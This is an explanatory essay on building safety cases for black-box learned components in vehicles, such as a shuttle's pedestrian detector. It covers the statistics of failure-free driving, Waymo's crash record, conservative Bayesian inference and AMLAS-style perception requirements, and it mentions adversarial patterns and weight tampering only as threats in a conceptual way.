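# Assuring black-box AI in vehicles with behavioural evidence and cybersecurity

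## What a black-box component is and what its safety argument must show

Modern road vehicles contain learned components, such as pedestrian detectors or trajectory planners, that engineers trained on data instead of writing line by line. A black-box component is a learned component whose assessor can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot derive its behaviour from its internals. The case for its safety therefore rests largely on behavioural evidence, meaning what the component or the whole vehicle does in tests, in simulation and in service. It also rests on cybersecurity, because a test result is weak evidence if someone tampered with the data behind it or has since altered the software.

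### The driving chain

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how engineers have traditionally split the driving task into stages. Cameras, radar, laser scanners (lidar) and satellite positioning provide raw measurements, which a localisation step combines with a map to locate the vehicle. Perception turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage can be hand-written code, a trained model or a mixture.

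Separating perception from planning makes faults easier to trace. If a vehicle brakes when it shouldn't, an engineer can check the object list to see whether perception detected an obstacle that was not there or planning mishandled a real one. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes being able to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the modular design.

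An end-to-end learned driver merges the stages into one model that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering and acceleration commands. Developers train the whole model together, using errors in the final driving output to adjust every layer, including those that process raw pixels. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++ with a single network.

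The label covers a wide range of designs, though. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep something like the old stages inside, such as bird's-eye views of the scene, grids of occupied space and internal variables that stand for single objects. UniAD, an influential research design, still has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers organised them around the final plan. An assessor may find a readable object list in the middle of an end-to-end driving system.

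It is doubtful how far a safety argument can rely on that list. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, observed that structure that emerges in training is unstable, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. Parts that developers train for a named purpose are more stable, but the downstream planner may use internal signals that the list omits. Salay and colleagues recommended that the main automotive safety standard should not encourage end-to-end learning. The industry has nevertheless moved towards end-to-end learning, which Nebot and Berrio Perez now describe as becoming a dominant commercial strategy.

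### A pedestrian detector in an urban shuttle

A pedestrian detector is a simpler example than a full end-to-end driving system. In this example, an electric shuttle carries passengers along a fixed city route at up to 30 km/h. A forward-facing camera feeds the detector, a neural network that outputs boxes around the people in each image, with a confidence score for each box. Conventional code triggers emergency braking when a box with a high enough score is in the shuttle's path and close to the shuttle. The shuttle's manufacturer bought the detector from a supplier.

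A pedestrian stepping into the road is one demand, meaning an occasion on which the detector must act correctly. The detector can fail by missing the pedestrian or by reporting one who is not there. A false report can also injure people if it causes a needless emergency stop on a shuttle with standing passengers.

The shuttle is invented, but a similar example has been published. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

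### Why a component is closed

People call a component a black box for reasons that have little to do with one another, and the remedies differ.

The reason that is hardest to remove is that people can read the network's weights, the numbers set by training, but cannot interpret them. Full disclosure does not help, because a manufacturer may have every weight in the detector and still be unable to tell from them whether the network will find a child in a dark coat. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives two causes. The network learns its own features from pixels, and most of these make no intuitive sense to a human. Large numbers of neurons with non-linear functions then obscure how a feature leads to an output. According to the paper, this limits evaluation mostly to statistical tests from outside the network.

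A component may also be a black box because its supplier withholds the details, which a better contract can remedy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) counts a proprietary function as a black box, separate from one too complicated for any human to comprehend. Even a ten-line rule is opaque to a customer who is not allowed to read it. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, several of them in the automotive sector. One who worked on automated driving said that the box was black simply because the supplier would not share all the details.

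A component can also be a black box because the assessor lacks access to material that others hold. An outside laboratory may get the shuttle and a test track while the manufacturer keeps the weights, the training data and the engineers' notes. The component's interface can also limit access by exposing only the final output. Four of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed had no access to internal states, and one of them could not tell whether an error came from classification, planning or execution. A legal right of inspection or a diagnostic port would solve much of this access problem.

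The shuttle's detector may well be closed in all of these ways. The supplier's files would still be worth opening because they contain the version history and the record of where the training images came from, and the component's integrity depends on both. However, nobody could determine how the detector behaves just by reading those files.

### Opaque does not mean random

Engineers long kept AI out of safety functions for two reasons, according to *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025), an article in Readout, the technical journal of the instrument maker HORIBA. The reasons were that such systems are a "closed box" and that they are "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input might give different results on different occasions. The article's example of non-determinism is a system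 that behaves differently after its learning data is updated, but the systems before and after the update are two different components.

A detector with frozen weights is a fixed function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the image, θ the weights and y the set of bounding boxes. As long as the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way, the same image always gives the same boxes. The detector is still opaque, because knowing y for a million images does not determine y for a new one.

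Sensitivity to small input changes is one of several other things that can be mistaken for randomness. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?* that slight variations in the input can change the output of such models significantly. A model might detect a pedestrian in one frame and none in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. On the test track this looks like chance, but replaying the recorded frames reproduces it.

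Retraining on the same data can also produce a different network, because the optimisation can settle on a different solution, as Salay and colleagues point out. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that the computer in the finished system may represent numbers less precisely than the one used for training, and advises testing on the operational hardware where possible.

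When a component learns in service, its weights change while the vehicle is in use, so test results may apply to a version of the component that no longer exists. Nolte and colleagues treat learning in service as an additional category of challenges and set it aside. The shuttle's detector does not learn in service.

Repeating a test on the same image adds almost no evidence about a frozen component. The uncertainty is in which images it will encounter on the road, so a figure such as "one miss in a thousand demands" depends on both the detector and the roads where it is used.

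### What conventional software assurance relies on

Assurance means giving grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. In the traditional method, as Wooderson and colleagues describe it, engineers design a system level by level, down to software units small enough to analyse and test in detail on their own, such as a short C function.

One such unit in the shuttle's braking code computes the stopping distance d = vt + v²/2a from the speed v, the delay t before the brakes take effect and the deceleration a. At 30 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance is about 11 metres. A reviewer can trace the requirement "stop before the pedestrian" to this line of code and check the formula. A tester can test it at standstill and top speed, then add tests until every statement and branch has run at least once. Structural coverage measures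 how much of the code the tests have run.

None of these steps works for the detector, starting with tracing. ISO 26262, the automotive standard that Salay and colleagues analysed, assumes that developers fully specify a component's behaviour and check each refinement against its specification. A training set cannot serve as that specification because it is necessarily incomplete. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements, and no particular weight in the network corresponds to the requirement "find pedestrians who carry umbrellas".

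It is also unclear whether a full specification could exist. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People understand such categories partly through examples, which suggests that this kind of function may require machine learning. Partial rules are still possible. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, a filter can discard taller detections.

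Code review and structural coverage can't show whether a neural network behaves correctly, because the program that runs it is mostly loops that multiply and add. A reviewer can approve every line without learning whether the network recognises pedestrians. A single image executes nearly all of the program, so structural coverage approaches 100% after one test. The code has no separate branch for pedestrians in dark coats, so testers can't use coverage to discover that they haven't tested that case.

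Learned components are also harder to repair. A programmer can look for the faulty line when an ordinary unit fails a test, but Dstl observes that it can be difficult to know how to change a learned component that fails. Practitioners told Heyn and colleagues that they also lack failure models, which describe step by step how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails, because they cannot break the learned model into smaller parts.

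Some established software safety techniques still apply to learned components. The edition of ISO 26262 in force in 2017 listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for the unit level, and Salay and colleagues assessed whether they suit learned components. Boundary-value analysis applies unchanged, as does fault injection, in which testers break links in the network or change weights at random and observe the effect. Walk-throughs need adapting, and a ban on using one variable name for several things has no counterpart in a trained model. Most of the techniques that apply unchanged do not involve examining the software's internals, which is why so much of the safety argument shifts to behavioural evidence.

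A learned component also has an error rate, as a worn brake sensor does, so assessors must assume it will sometimes fail. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees complained that ISO 26262 gives guidance on acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software.

### How much of the difficulty is due to AI

Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and German industry, think that research, standards and regulation separate "AI" and "classic" assurance problems too sharply. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation, whatever kind of software they use.

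In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked vehicles, and an automated vehicle that passes too fast will be unable to stop. The hazard arises because the specification does not mention hidden areas that may contain people, so hand-written software built to the same specification would hit the same pedestrian. A requirement specific to AI, that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas, comes only afterwards. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that established safety processes still apply but need supplements.

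The objection is right about requirements, since an assessor who began with the shuttle's neural network could easily miss the parked cars. But Nolte and colleagues themselves accept that the black-box nature of a trained model hinders structural assurance. Once the specification is right, a reviewer can inspect hand-written code to check whether it meets the specification. Confidence that the detector meets its specification has to come mainly from tests, even if the rest of the work overlaps.

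### Terms, standards and the safety case

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the shuttle failing to brake for a pedestrian in its path. ISO 26262 limits the term "hazard" to harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and Salay and colleagues wanted to loosen that limit.

Security is protection against deliberate interference. A threat is a possible act of such interference, such as someone swapping the detector's weights file during a workshop visit. A threat matters for safety when it can cause a hazard, so hazard analysis has to include attackers as a possible cause.

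The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving function is designed to work. For the shuttle, it might be the fixed route, at up to 30 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, without snow. Dstl makes a related distinction between the input domain, which contains every array of pixels the software accepts, most of them meaningless, and the operational domain, which contains the inputs the component is expected to receive in use. The operational domain includes pictures from a faulty camera and pictures an attacker has manipulated, both of which are missing from a test set of ordinary street scenes.

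Four standards divide up the ground:

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise with nothing broken because the function as designed is not good enough for the situation.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI elements in vehicles and, as Wooderson and colleagues explain, supplements ISO 26262 instead of replacing it.
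- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles from concept to decommissioning.

McDermid and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) build their safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts a property of the system, and is an assumption if nobody justifies it. Evidence is factual material such as a test log, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

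Suppose the claim is that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand on the shuttle's route, and the evidence is a log of tests with few misses. The argument must show that the test scenes represent the route. If every scene dates from July, the argument is bad even if the log is flawless. Dstl advises looking for evidence against the system as well as for it, and suspects that anyone who finds no evidence against it has not looked hard enough.

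### The five premises

The safety case for a black-box component can take the form of five premises:

- Behaviour premise: the component met its safety requirements in tests that represent its operational design domain.
- Integrity premise: the component running in the vehicle is the one that the assessor tested, and nobody tampered with its training and test data.
- Input premise: the inputs that reach the component in service are authentic and resemble those of the tests.
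- Containment premise: when the component's output is unsafe all the same, a runtime guard prevents harm. A runtime guard is a simpler mechanism that watches the component and overrides it when the vehicle is about to break a safety limit.
- Continuity premise: the other four premises stay true as software, roads and attackers change.

The conclusion is that, within the operational design domain, the risk of harm from the component's unsafe outputs is acceptably low and remains so.

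A test result gives the failure rate of one set of weights on one collection of inputs. That rate carries over to the shuttle that people meet on the street only if both premises hold. The integrity premise is that the shuttle runs the weights that were tested. The input premise is that its camera inputs are authentic and resemble the test inputs. Those two conditions can fail separately. Snow can make authentic inputs unlike the test inputs, and an attacker can replay an old recording that resembles them.

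Containment enters as a second factor. If only unsafe outputs can lead to harm, and the guard prevents harm whenever it works, then for each demand

P(harm) ≤ P(unsafe output) × P(guard fails, given an unsafe output).

If the component gives one unsafe output in 1,000 demands and the guard fails in one of 100 such cases, harm follows at most once in 100,000 demands. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how often the guard fails given an unsafe output. If the guard uses the same camera as the detector and low sun blinds that camera, the two fail together and the true rate of harm rises towards one in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming that failures are independent.

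The behaviour premise still matters when the guard is strong. A shuttle whose guard stops it at every corner is safe but useless, and one engineer told Heyn and colleagues that safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

The continuity premise corresponds to a question that Bloomfield and colleagues ask about any such system, which is whether it will remain trustworthy after a sound start. For the shuttle, the question may arise within months, when the supplier retrains the detector on more night-time images and sends out new weights. The new version may well be better on average, but the old tests were run on a different function, so the behaviour premise has no evidence for the new version until someone tests it.

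## How much failure-free driving proves

The most direct test of the behaviour premise is to drive the whole vehicle and count its failures. This method suits a black-box component because it doesn't require understanding the vehicle's internals, but it takes a large number of demands.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the shuttle has an unknown probability p of failing on any one demand, and it has handled n demands in a row without a failure. If the demands are independent, a run like that has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

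(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The shuttle therefore has to handle about 30,000 demands without a failure to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If 50 pedestrians a day step out in front of it, that takes 600 days. If the shuttle fails once along the way, the claim can still be supported, but the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the shuttle needs about 47,000 demands in total.

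*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the shuttle's true failure rate were worse than the bound, a failure-free run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the shuttle has a 95% chance of being good enough.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to deaths on American roads, with each mile as one demand. The 2013 rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance required, 275 million miles without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

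Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and a safer fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a tenth of the human rate would fail about one time in four.

Once deaths occur, the required mileage grows quickly. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

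Some objections to these figures concern details. Driverless Future, a blog on automated vehicles, points out that one crash can kill several people, so RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. On the blog's figures, that would raise the required mileage by about 9%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's multi-billion-mile results use a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But the 5-billion-mile case involves about 43 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable, and the 275-million-mile result does not use it.

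Derek Jones raised a more basic objection on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025. He asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking what a developer can show before mass operation begins. Putting 100,000 cars on the road to find out whether they are safe enough to be there assumes that they are. He compared the problem with certifying an airliner, where most large types have turned out to be safe but the regulator still has to decide whether the new one will be.

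### Three assumptions and how they fail

The bound holds if the demands are independent, the software stays the same and the test driving is representative of driving in service. Any of these conditions can fail on the shuttle's route without anyone noticing.

Suppose the 30,000 demands come from 300 commuters who each cross in front of the shuttle 100 times, in the same coat at the same hour. If the detector's success depends mostly on the person, the test has closer to 300 independent demands, so the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

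A software change restarts the count of failure-free demands. If the supplier sends new weights after 20,000 of 30,000 demands, the current detector has only 10,000 failure-free demands, and its own bound is 3 in 10,000. Developers might prefer to fit a curve to the falling rate at which safety drivers take over. Zhao and colleagues accept such curves for planning but not as a direct basis for safety decisions.

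The mix of conditions matters just as much. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the failure probability per demand as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the component gets wrong. Engineers call the set of probabilities for all possible inputs the operational profile.

Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 by day and 1 in 500 after dark. If only 1% of the test demands happen after dark, the overall rate is about 3 in 100,000, and the shuttle has a 41% chance of getting through 30,000 demands without a miss. If 20% of the demands in service happen after dark, the rate is about 4 in 10,000, four times the limit the test seemed to establish.

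Strigini agrees that such assumptions are "normally wrong". He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal conditions will also lack it under real ones.

### Starting from a prior belief

The plain bound leaves out everything the engineers knew before the first test drive. With Bayesian inference, they can use that knowledge by stating how probable they think each failure rate is, then updating those probabilities with the test results. But usually nobody can justify a complete probability curve. An assessor who picks one for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when a test has produced no failures.

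Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no vehicle could go, because tyres and engines also fail. Infinitely many curves fit those statements. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. After n clean demands, the confidence that the failure rate is no worse than p is at least

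θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a vehicle that meets the goal barely meets it, and one that misses the goal is only slightly worse than p, so it is as hard as possible to detect.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's problem. They assumed 90% confidence, before any road testing, that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. That is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. Reaching 95% confidence then takes 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With a prior confidence of 10%, it takes 476 million, more than the 275 million needed without a prior.

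The same formula works for the shuttle. Let the goal be 1 failure in a million demands and the claim 1 in 10,000:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 50% | about 30,000 |
| 10% | about 52,000 |

If the assessor starts at even odds, the method requires about as much testing as the plain bound does. It reduces testing only if the assessor already thinks the vehicle is probably very good. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says the method could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify driving fewer miles.

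Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% prior belief on simulation, the record of similar systems and, above all, simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For a black-box component, much of the prior belief therefore comes from the runtime guard. The assessor can legitimately rely on the guard in this way for a claim about the whole vehicle, but can't then count it again under the containment premise.

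The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many failure-free miles are driven, because the assessor never expressed a belief about anything better. A death greatly increases the mileage required. After one death, supporting a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with this method, even with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion in a standard Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior.

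Moving to a new city can require more driving than the first city did. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million failure-free miles in one city. If the developer is 99% confident that they will be at least as safe in the next, they need another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, they need 170 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that the calculation for the first city starts from a strong belief that the cars meet the engineering goal, whereas the calculation for the second starts from a weaker belief that they are no less safe there than in the first.

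Strigini sums up the later work by saying that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could have before it. He and Bev Littlewood made the same point about airliners in 1993. For a target of one accident in a billion flight hours, flying before certification added almost nothing to what the engineers could already claim.

### The record of a large fleet

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

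Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. For injury crashes of any severity, it also corrects for an estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
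| any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| an injured pedestrian | about 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact, although it is also uncertain. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that the uncertainty in under-reporting is hard to calculate. But for common injuries, the gap between Waymo and the benchmark is so wide that moderate errors in the benchmark would not close it.

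Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes Waymo's analysis of over 220 million miles as peer-reviewed. But Waymo says the methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and the latest crash comparison among the papers it lists covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that paper's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

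The most useful independent check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers reviewed the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that was 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

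IIHS's overall result agrees with Waymo's, but its results vary a lot by city. It found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right because they count different kinds of crash over different years. A single percentage for "safety" should therefore be quoted with the kind of crash it counts.

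The benchmark is also open to challenge because it includes drunk and drowsy drivers and old cars. Insurance claims allow a separate comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90% fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, since nobody records how many miles they drive.

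Where the fleet operates also limits what the record proves. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes to compare. The release on the road today therefore accounts for an unknown share of the record.

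Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. It considers the current data system too weak to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix of crash types can't show how often cars crash.

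### Deaths are still too rare to count

At the national fatality rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, but the 95% reduction in that category doesn't show that deaths alone fell by the same percentage.

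Although the fleet's mileage has almost reached RAND's 275 million, the zero-failure bound does not apply, because the record includes at least one death. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes how a human driver going 98 mph hit a queue of cars at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025, killing someone in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo waiting in the queue. Even if that were the only death, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09.

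Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so this one is included even though the Waymo did nothing wrong. Excluding it would be fair only if blameless drivers were also removed from the human figures, and police data rarely allow that.

With so few events, one crash can change the conclusion. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's rate of fatal or serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller rejects the claim and notes that the San Francisco crash accounts for a third of the statistical case for it. Without that crash, the ratio would fall to about 1. Professional drivers are a fair benchmark, but a handful of crashes can't firmly establish whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than theirs.

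### What the fleet record says about one component

A vehicle's record reflects the combined performance of its detector, planner, guard and brakes, as well as other road users' ability to get out of the way. The earlier example of harm in 1 of 100,000 demands assumed a fairly good detector and a modest guard. A detector that fails once in 10 demands, paired with a guard that fails once in 10,000, would cause harm at the same rate.

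Bloomfield and colleagues encountered a small version of this when they tested an automated golf cart on rollers in a laboratory. The cart's image detector often labelled a panel printed with the back of a car as a "bed". The cart also had a lidar monitor that could brake for anything too close, however the detector labelled it, and errors in measuring distance sometimes made the cart brake for an object that was a safe distance away. Someone reading a log that recorded only whether the cart stopped could have credited the detector with stops it didn't cause. These were early tests, and the panel's blank margins probably caused the wrong label, so we can't infer from these results how often the detector would fail on a road.

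This matters when a component is moved to a different vehicle. Suppose the shuttle's supplier advertises that its detector has driven 50 million miles in robotaxis without a serious injury. Those robotaxis had lidar and radar to catch what the camera missed, but the shuttle's detector has one forward-facing camera. The shuttle's manufacturer can't tell from the robotaxis' mileage how often the detector was wrong, so the detector needs tests of its own. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system and the learned component separately before combining the results.

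### Attacks that nobody has tried

Every calculation so far assumes that demands arise from traffic and weather at a steady rate, but an attacker can choose them. Suppose someone discovers a printed pattern that makes the shuttle's detector miss anyone who wears it. Nobody wore the pattern during the 30,000 clean demands, so it didn't affect the result. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 starts wearing it, the failure rate of the unchanged software rises to at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit that the test supported.

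More miles of ordinary driving would not have revealed the weakness. Conservative Bayesian inference would also have missed it, unless the assessor had allowed for attackers in the prior belief. Kalra and Paddock named crashes from cyberattacks as a new risk of automated vehicles, but their formula cannot estimate it. An attack on the software could also reach thousands of vehicles on the same day, so their failures would not be independent. A fleet with no known attacks in 271 million miles may have good defences, or it may not have interested a capable attacker yet, and an assessor cannot tell which from the mileage.

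## Specifying and testing a perception component from the outside

To test the detector on its own, the shuttle's manufacturer needs a measurable requirement. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and engineers return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

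Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through the automotive AI standard in much the same way for the British standards body BSI. Both documents follow a stop-sign detector and Hawkins helped write both, so their agreement is not independent support for the method. The SMIRK team, which built the pedestrian-braking demonstrator from the first section, used AMLAS as outsiders, although the AMLAS developers gave them a workshop.

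### From a vehicle hazard to a number

Hawkins starts from the hazard of a vehicle driving past a stop sign. A safety analysis sets how many missed signs are tolerable per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Engineers then use the braking distance, the camera's frame rate and the number of frames the decision software needs to turn that chance into a requirement to detect the sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Hawkins does not publish the tolerable number of misses or the arithmetic that leads to 95%, so readers cannot check the figure.

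The shuttle's detection range follows from the stopping-distance formula in the first section, which gave 11 metres for hard braking on a dry road. Standing passengers need gentler braking, say 1.5 m/s². Suppose also that the braking code needs half a second of images before it acts on a detection. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 4.2 metres in that half second, another 4.2 metres before the brakes take effect and 23 metres while it slows down. The detector must therefore find pedestrians from about 32 metres away.

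The miss rate is harder to set because the camera gives the detector several chances at each pedestrian. Suppose the code brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least three of five frames. If the detector misses 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the shuttle fails to brake for about 1 pedestrian in 860. But if the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame, for example those in dark coats, the shuttle fails to brake for 1 pedestrian in 20, even though the detector's miss rate per frame is still 5%.

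A specification needs to limit errors across consecutive frames as well as in single frames. In SMIRK's specification, Borg and colleagues required that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame.

Position determines whether the braking code treats a person as standing in the road or on the pavement. SMIRK's limit for position error is 50 centimetres. Hawkins allows 1.2 metres for stop signs, which would be too loose for a shuttle that passes people waiting at the kerb.

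False detections also need a limit. Hawkins allows a false stop sign in up to 1% of frames, which at ten frames a second means one every ten seconds on average. A vehicle that braked for each one would be unusable, so the limit makes sense only if the decision software waits until the sign appears in several frames. SMIRK's limit is 0.1% of images, and its radar must first detect an object less than four seconds from a collision.

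Requirements do not transfer safely between vehicles. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian to be highly controllable, because SMIRK assists a human driver who can still brake, but needless braking to be almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no time to counteract it. If the shuttle has no driver, a missed pedestrian is no longer controllable in that way, and SMIRK's allowance of 7% missed frames within 50 metres may be far too generous. SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy came from an AMLAS example, and the team then checked in simulation that it was adequate.

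### From metres to image scores

The software that trains and tests a detector compares the detector's box with the labelled box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, rather than a measurement in metres. Hawkins combines the three stop-sign requirements into one score, mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that aren't there or places boxes badly. The detector must score at least 0.90.

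A composite score is dangerous if better-fitting boxes can make up for more missed signs. Engineers therefore have to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees that the original limits are met. Hawkins asks them to calculate distances from video and show that any box that fails the image score also fails the distance limit. Safety requires the converse, that every box outside the distance limit also fails the image score. Otherwise a detector could pass despite placing a sign two metres from its true position.

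The scores can also make a detector look worse than it is. SMIRK counts a box as a false positive if its IoU with the label is below 0.5. In one test image, the label stretched downwards to include what was probably a single pixel of the pedestrian, so the detector's box scored only 0.3. Braking for that false positive would have been correct. Borg and colleagues spent considerable time agreeing on what these terms meant, and reserved "ghost braking" for needless braking.

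### Data requirements and separate test sets

AMLAS requires data that is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The stop-sign example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. To make the data relevant, engineers removed signs that British roads do not have. For accuracy, they trained labellers to draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part, and checked random samples. They balanced the classes by merging rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarding surplus images of speed-limit signs.

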